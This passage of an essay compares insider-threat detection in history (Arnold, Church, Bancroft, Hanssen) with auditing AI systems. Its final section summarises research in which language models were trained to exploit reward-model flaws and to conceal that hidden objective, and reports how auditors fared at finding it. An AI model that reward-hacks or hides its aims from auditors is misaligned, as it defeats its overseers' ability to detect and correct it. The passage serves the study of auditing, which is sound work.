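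Even so, Arnold's sixteen months without exposure are weak evidence of how likely exposure was. If the risk was the same every month, a 5 per cent monthly risk would have given him a 44 per cent chance of lasting that long (0.95^16). At 10 per cent, the chance would have been 19 per cent, and at 17 per cent, about 5 per cent. A monthly risk much above 17 per cent is therefore unlikely, but almost any lower risk is consistent with his case. The talks also lapsed between August 1779 and the following spring. If only the eight or so active months count, even a 30 per cent monthly risk would have left him a 6 per cent chance of going undetected.

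### Benjamin Church and Edward Bancroft

Two other men spied on the Americans from trusted positions during the war. Dr Benjamin Church ran the Continental Army's hospital. In July 1775 he wrote a letter in cipher to the British in Boston. The text published by the National Park Service ends with "Make use of every precaution or I perish". His mistress was supposed to get the letter to them, but it reached Washington by a roundabout route. HISTORY.com's *General Washington informs Congress of espionage* quotes Washington's report of 5 October that he had the woman detained and that she resisted questioning "for a long time".

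Washington learned of Church's letter about ten weeks after its date because somebody had intercepted it. Parsons also had a traitor's letter, from Arnold, in September 1780, but he put it aside. The letters may have met different fates because of how they hid their meaning. Church's was visibly in cipher, which gave people a reason to keep asking about it. Arnold wrote as a merchant, so Parsons could read every word and see only business.

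The argument over Church's guilt continued even after his letter was deciphered. When the Massachusetts House tried him that October, he cited a passage in the letter as proof of his innocence. Boston 1775's *He particularly enlarged his accounts of our ammunition"?* (2023) reports that some historians have wondered whether he had arranged for his readers to understand the opposite, or was sincerely trying to reconcile the royal authorities to the American cause. The blog concludes that Church was repeating what people around the camp commonly believed that summer.

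Edward Bancroft moved among the American diplomats in France and spied on them for Britain. Journal of the American Revolution's *On His Majesty's Secret Service* (2013) describes how Americans continued to regard him as a loyal man who had served them well. They turned instead on the diplomat Silas Deane, after New York printers published stolen letters in which he said America could not win and should make peace. Brewminate's *Edward Bancroft, Double Agent* (2024) dates Bancroft's exposure to 1891, more than a century after the war, when British diplomatic papers became public.

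Bancroft's motives would have been hard to spot. According to *Edward Bancroft* (2011), a CIA journal's review of Schaeper's biography, Bancroft thought of himself as a subject of the British Empire and hoped it would stay whole. Many colonists had felt the same before the war, so an old remark to that effect would have proved nothing.

The more important difference from Arnold is that Bancroft's spying did not have to end in a visible loss, such as a captured fortress, that the Americans would have to explain. He only passed on information. Arnold was in much the same position while he was only selling news, and if he had stopped there, historians might not have learned of it until Clinton's papers reached Michigan in 1927. The inference from accidental discovery is therefore too pessimistic about catching plots that end in an open disaster, and may be too optimistic about catching those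 that only make things somewhat worse.

### Luck, or people doing their jobs?

André might have gone free if he had shown his pass first, but his capture seems less a matter of luck given how many people could have interfered with him. Arnold could not have chosen or briefed all of the boatmen, gunners and sentries, the suspicious captain, and the men beside the road.

If five such people each had an independent 15 per cent chance of stopping the plot, the chance that at least one would stop it would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. Luck would still determine which of them did, but a discovery by someone would not be surprising.

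If all five people rely on one man's word, they are hardly more use than one person, and the chance of detection is closer to 15 per cent than to 56. Here most of them relied on Arnold's signature. Captain Boyd read it by lamplight and let André go on. Livingston let Smith's boat through because he believed Arnold had sent it.

The plot failed where Arnold's authority counted least. The men at Tarrytown were watching the road on their own initiative, and Jameson bypassed Arnold when he sent the papers on. This supports the view that independent people made a lucky discovery more likely, but only the few who were really independent. Independence was not enough by itself, since Parsons ignored the "Gustavus" letter without anyone telling him to.

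### How investigators caught later spies

Studies of many spies are a better guide than a single capture to how often insiders escape notice. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, grouped by when they began.

| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
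| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Spied for 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Spied for 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Arnold's sixteen months would put him in the fourth row, so his run was not unusually long. Herbig finds the decline in long careers heartening. Some of that decline is probably an illusion, because a person who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the table leaves out anyone who has not been caught.

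The same gap affects every study of this kind. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), from a project that preceded Herbig's, could also count only the spies who had been discovered. A similar survey in Bancroft's lifetime would have left him out because his spying was still unknown.

Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, studied 139 Americans charged with spying. Of the detected spies who did not defect, investigators caught 23 per cent on their first attempt at spying between 1945 and 1977, and 38 per cent from 1978 onwards. Taylor and Snow attribute the rise partly to more skilful investigators and partly to a 1978 law that set up a secret court to authorise electronic surveillance. The court approved about 530 requests a year between 1980 and 1994, whereas the Attorney General had approved about 177 a year without warrants from 1965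 to 1974.

The spies' own blunders also helped to catch them. At least 16 telephoned or walked into the Soviet Embassy to offer secrets, and the FBI intercepted every one. Another threw a package of documents over the embassy wall, and the Soviets, thinking it was a bomb, called the fire department. Taylor and Snow worry that a careful spy "might be very difficult to catch". André blundered in a similar way by keeping the papers in his stockings, so the case shows more about how a careless conspirator fails than about how a careful one would.

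Spies are also exposed by people on the other side, such as defectors or agents inside the foreign intelligence service. According to *Treason 101*, a guide to how spies are caught, this happened to about half of the arrested Americans who had held security clearances. Investigators with such a source don't need to find anything odd in the spy's conduct. A well-placed American agent at Clinton's headquarters could have exposed Arnold however good his pretexts were.

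### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked against Soviet intelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) draws on more than 200 interviews and 368,000 pages of records. It attributes his years of escaping detection to weak security and rejects the idea that he was a "master spy".

Hanssen used pretexts much as Arnold did. In the early 1990s he broke into his colleagues' computer files, grew nervous, and reported the break-in himself, saying he had found a flaw in the system. Nobody questioned him. Later the FBI's technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software, and he told them he only wanted to connect a colour printer. He suffered no consequences, and nobody put the incident in his file.

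Hanssen's brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, told a supervisor in 1990 about $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser. The supervisor dismissed the report, partly because no rule required him to pass it on. Hanssen also searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address. The system could record such searches, but the FBI did not review the records unless someone had already made an allegation.

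The investigators did look for a pattern, but the one they found led them to suspect the wrong man. They decided early on that the spy worked at the CIA and focused on one of its officers. When his behaviour was ambiguous, they took it as confirmation. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that described him as a major spy, although several senior managers had serious doubts. The FBI identified Hanssen, the actual spy, only after receiving information about him in late 2000, and later exonerated the CIA officer.

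A separate commission led by William Webster, a former FBI and CIA director, found that Hanssen had reached case files "freely and without detection" (Route Fifty, *FBI study*, 2002). Government Executive's *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002) adds that agents saw security measures as bureaucratic and feared that security work would damage their careers. Lamb and Varick had less protection than these agents and no office to report to, so it is hard to blame them for not doing better.

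### Safeguards and their costs

Warning signs are common before an insider acts. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the culprits had already worried their supervisors or colleagues. That figure does not make worry a reliable test of disloyalty, because it leaves out how many loyal employees also worry their colleagues. At West Point, Smith worried Arnold's aides and Arnold worried Lamb, but a fair number of honest generals would have worried someone too. The safeguards that follow depend less on judging character.

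Washington could have sent an officer to West Point, unannounced, to count the men in the redoubts. In mid-September the officer would have found about 1,000 where Washington seemed to expect 1,500. Washington could have ordered the woodcutters back even if the officer had not learned why the men were missing. Similarly, when Washington himself visited on 25 September, he saw that the defences were in bad shape before he suspected anyone.

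Inspections take good officers away from an army that is short of them, and people learn to prepare for inspections. Bunn and Sagan describe mock attacks on the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, where managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. The contractor's guards were rated "outstanding" and earned $2.2 million in bonuses. An inspector can also be the traitor. Hanssen joined the FBI's inspection staff in 1990 and gave the KGB documents he had taken from the offices he visited.

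A second channel for objections would have let Lamb complain to headquarters without going through Arnold. Jameson used such a channel when he sent the captured papers to Washington by a separate rider, as Emerging Revolutionary War describes. But someone has to be responsible for acting on what arrives. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each thought the other was watching Nidal Hasan's messages before Hasan, an army major, killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. After the Hanssen case, the Inspector General recommended a single place for collecting adverse reports about FBI employees. A clerk with that job in 1780 might have put Lamb's complaint about missing men beside Arnold's letter warning Foote of an attack.

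A channel for colonels to report on their general to the commander-in-chief would also have brought in many complaints based on grudges. Arnold's enemies had been accusing him for years, and a general whose colonels report on him without his knowledge will find it hard to command. Too many reports can be as bad as none. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant, a new alarm system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and in 2012 the guards were slow to respond when an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters came through the fences.

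Another approach is to judge a decision by its effect on the defence, whatever the reason for it. Washington could have ordered Arnold never to let the garrison fall below 1,500 men without permission, for firewood or anything else. Arnold could not have used a pretext to get around that rule. He would have had to ask Washington before sending out the woodcutters, or else falsify his troop returns, which an inspector could have checked.

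Requiring a minimum number of men at their posts would have hindered an honest commander too. The garrison had nearly frozen the winter before and needed wood, and Washington had good reasons in July to take away far more men than Arnold ever sent out. The rule would also have protected only the number of men, so Arnold could have kept 1,500 at their posts and still given André the alarm orders.

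The last safeguard is to limit private contacts with the enemy. Washington could have required a second officer at every meeting, or a sealed record at headquarters of each agent's real name. His advice against seeing Robinson had a similar effect, since it ruled out an open meeting and left Arnold with a riskier one at night. But both requirements would put agents in more danger by letting more people know who they are. If each of those people is equally likely to betray a name, doubling their number roughly doubles the danger. Lafayette kept his spies' names from Arnold for this reason, and Hanssen's disclosures contributed to the execution of at least three American sources.

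Measures that single out suspects also risk accusing many loyal people, because traitors are so rare. Taylor and Snow put them at fewer than 1 in 100,000 people with access to secrets. A test that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of loyal people would accuse at least 1,000 of them for every traitor it could find. After Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, was arrested in 1994, FBI leaders rejected random lie-detector tests, largely for fear of false positives. The Inspector General recommended them anyway after Hanssen, although Ames had passed his.

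False accusations do lasting harm. Bunn and Sagan recall Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom the government indicted for stealing nuclear weapons designs to share with China. The government never proved this in court, and the judge apologised to him. A good reason to try headcounts and minimum garrisons first is that they don't require accusing anyone. Washington could have imposed both on every post without suggesting that he distrusted Arnold.

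### Audits of AI systems

AI researchers face a related problem, because a system could do useful work while pursuing an aim that its developers did not intend. Unlike historians, they can plant such an aim and see who finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a language model, a program that produces text, to exploit invented flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. One of these flaws was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The researchers also trained the model not to admit what it was doing.

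Four teams then investigated without knowing what the aim was. Three could examine the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. All three found the hidden aim, using searches of the data, carefully chosen questions and tools for interpreting the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, and it failed to find the aim. It was roughly in the position of Lamb, who could watch Arnold's conduct but not read his letters. However, only one team worked under this restriction, and on only one model.

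*AuditBench* (Conmy, 2026) complicates the lesson. It describes 56 models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, and an AI agent that investigates them with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that only question a model from outside, although tools that look inside it sometimes helped. Tools that worked well when tested alone often helped the agent much less. Models that had learned the hidden behaviour from written documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made models harder to audit.

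The two results are compatible, since the successful teams in 2025 were human and also had the training data. Together they suggest that access helps only an investigator who can use it. Neither measures the harm of a false accusation, which Hanssen's CIA colleague suffered. All 56 models have something to find, so success with them cannot show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

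An AI company can also let in an outside reviewer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by the company Anthropic, on whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR saw non-public material and promised to publish another review if Anthropic's revised public version changed in ways that affected METR's opinions.

These evaluators are more like an officer sent by Washington than one of Arnold's colonels, because they can report to people outside the company. But the company still decides whether to admit them, whereas Washington did not need Arnold's consent to inspect West Point.

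An AI system is in some ways much easier to investigate than a general. Auditors can copy it and put it in the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail at a time. Washington had no way to test whether Arnold would still have sent out the woodcutters in August 1780 if the storehouses had been full of fuel. Auditors can also examine a model's weights, even if they understand only some of what they find.

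The comparison fails in the other direction when a plan is too complex for people to understand. Any experienced officer could have said roughly what an honest commander would do at West Point. Villefranche had worked out how many men the defences needed, and Greene could see that the works were unfinished. If an AI system produced a plan that no human expert could have written or followed, reviewers might have no honest version to compare it with. They could ask a second system for one, but if both systems had learned from similar data, they might share the same fault. Reviewers could also judge the plan by its results where those are quick and easy to measure, but at West Point the first clear result might have been the fortress's surrender.
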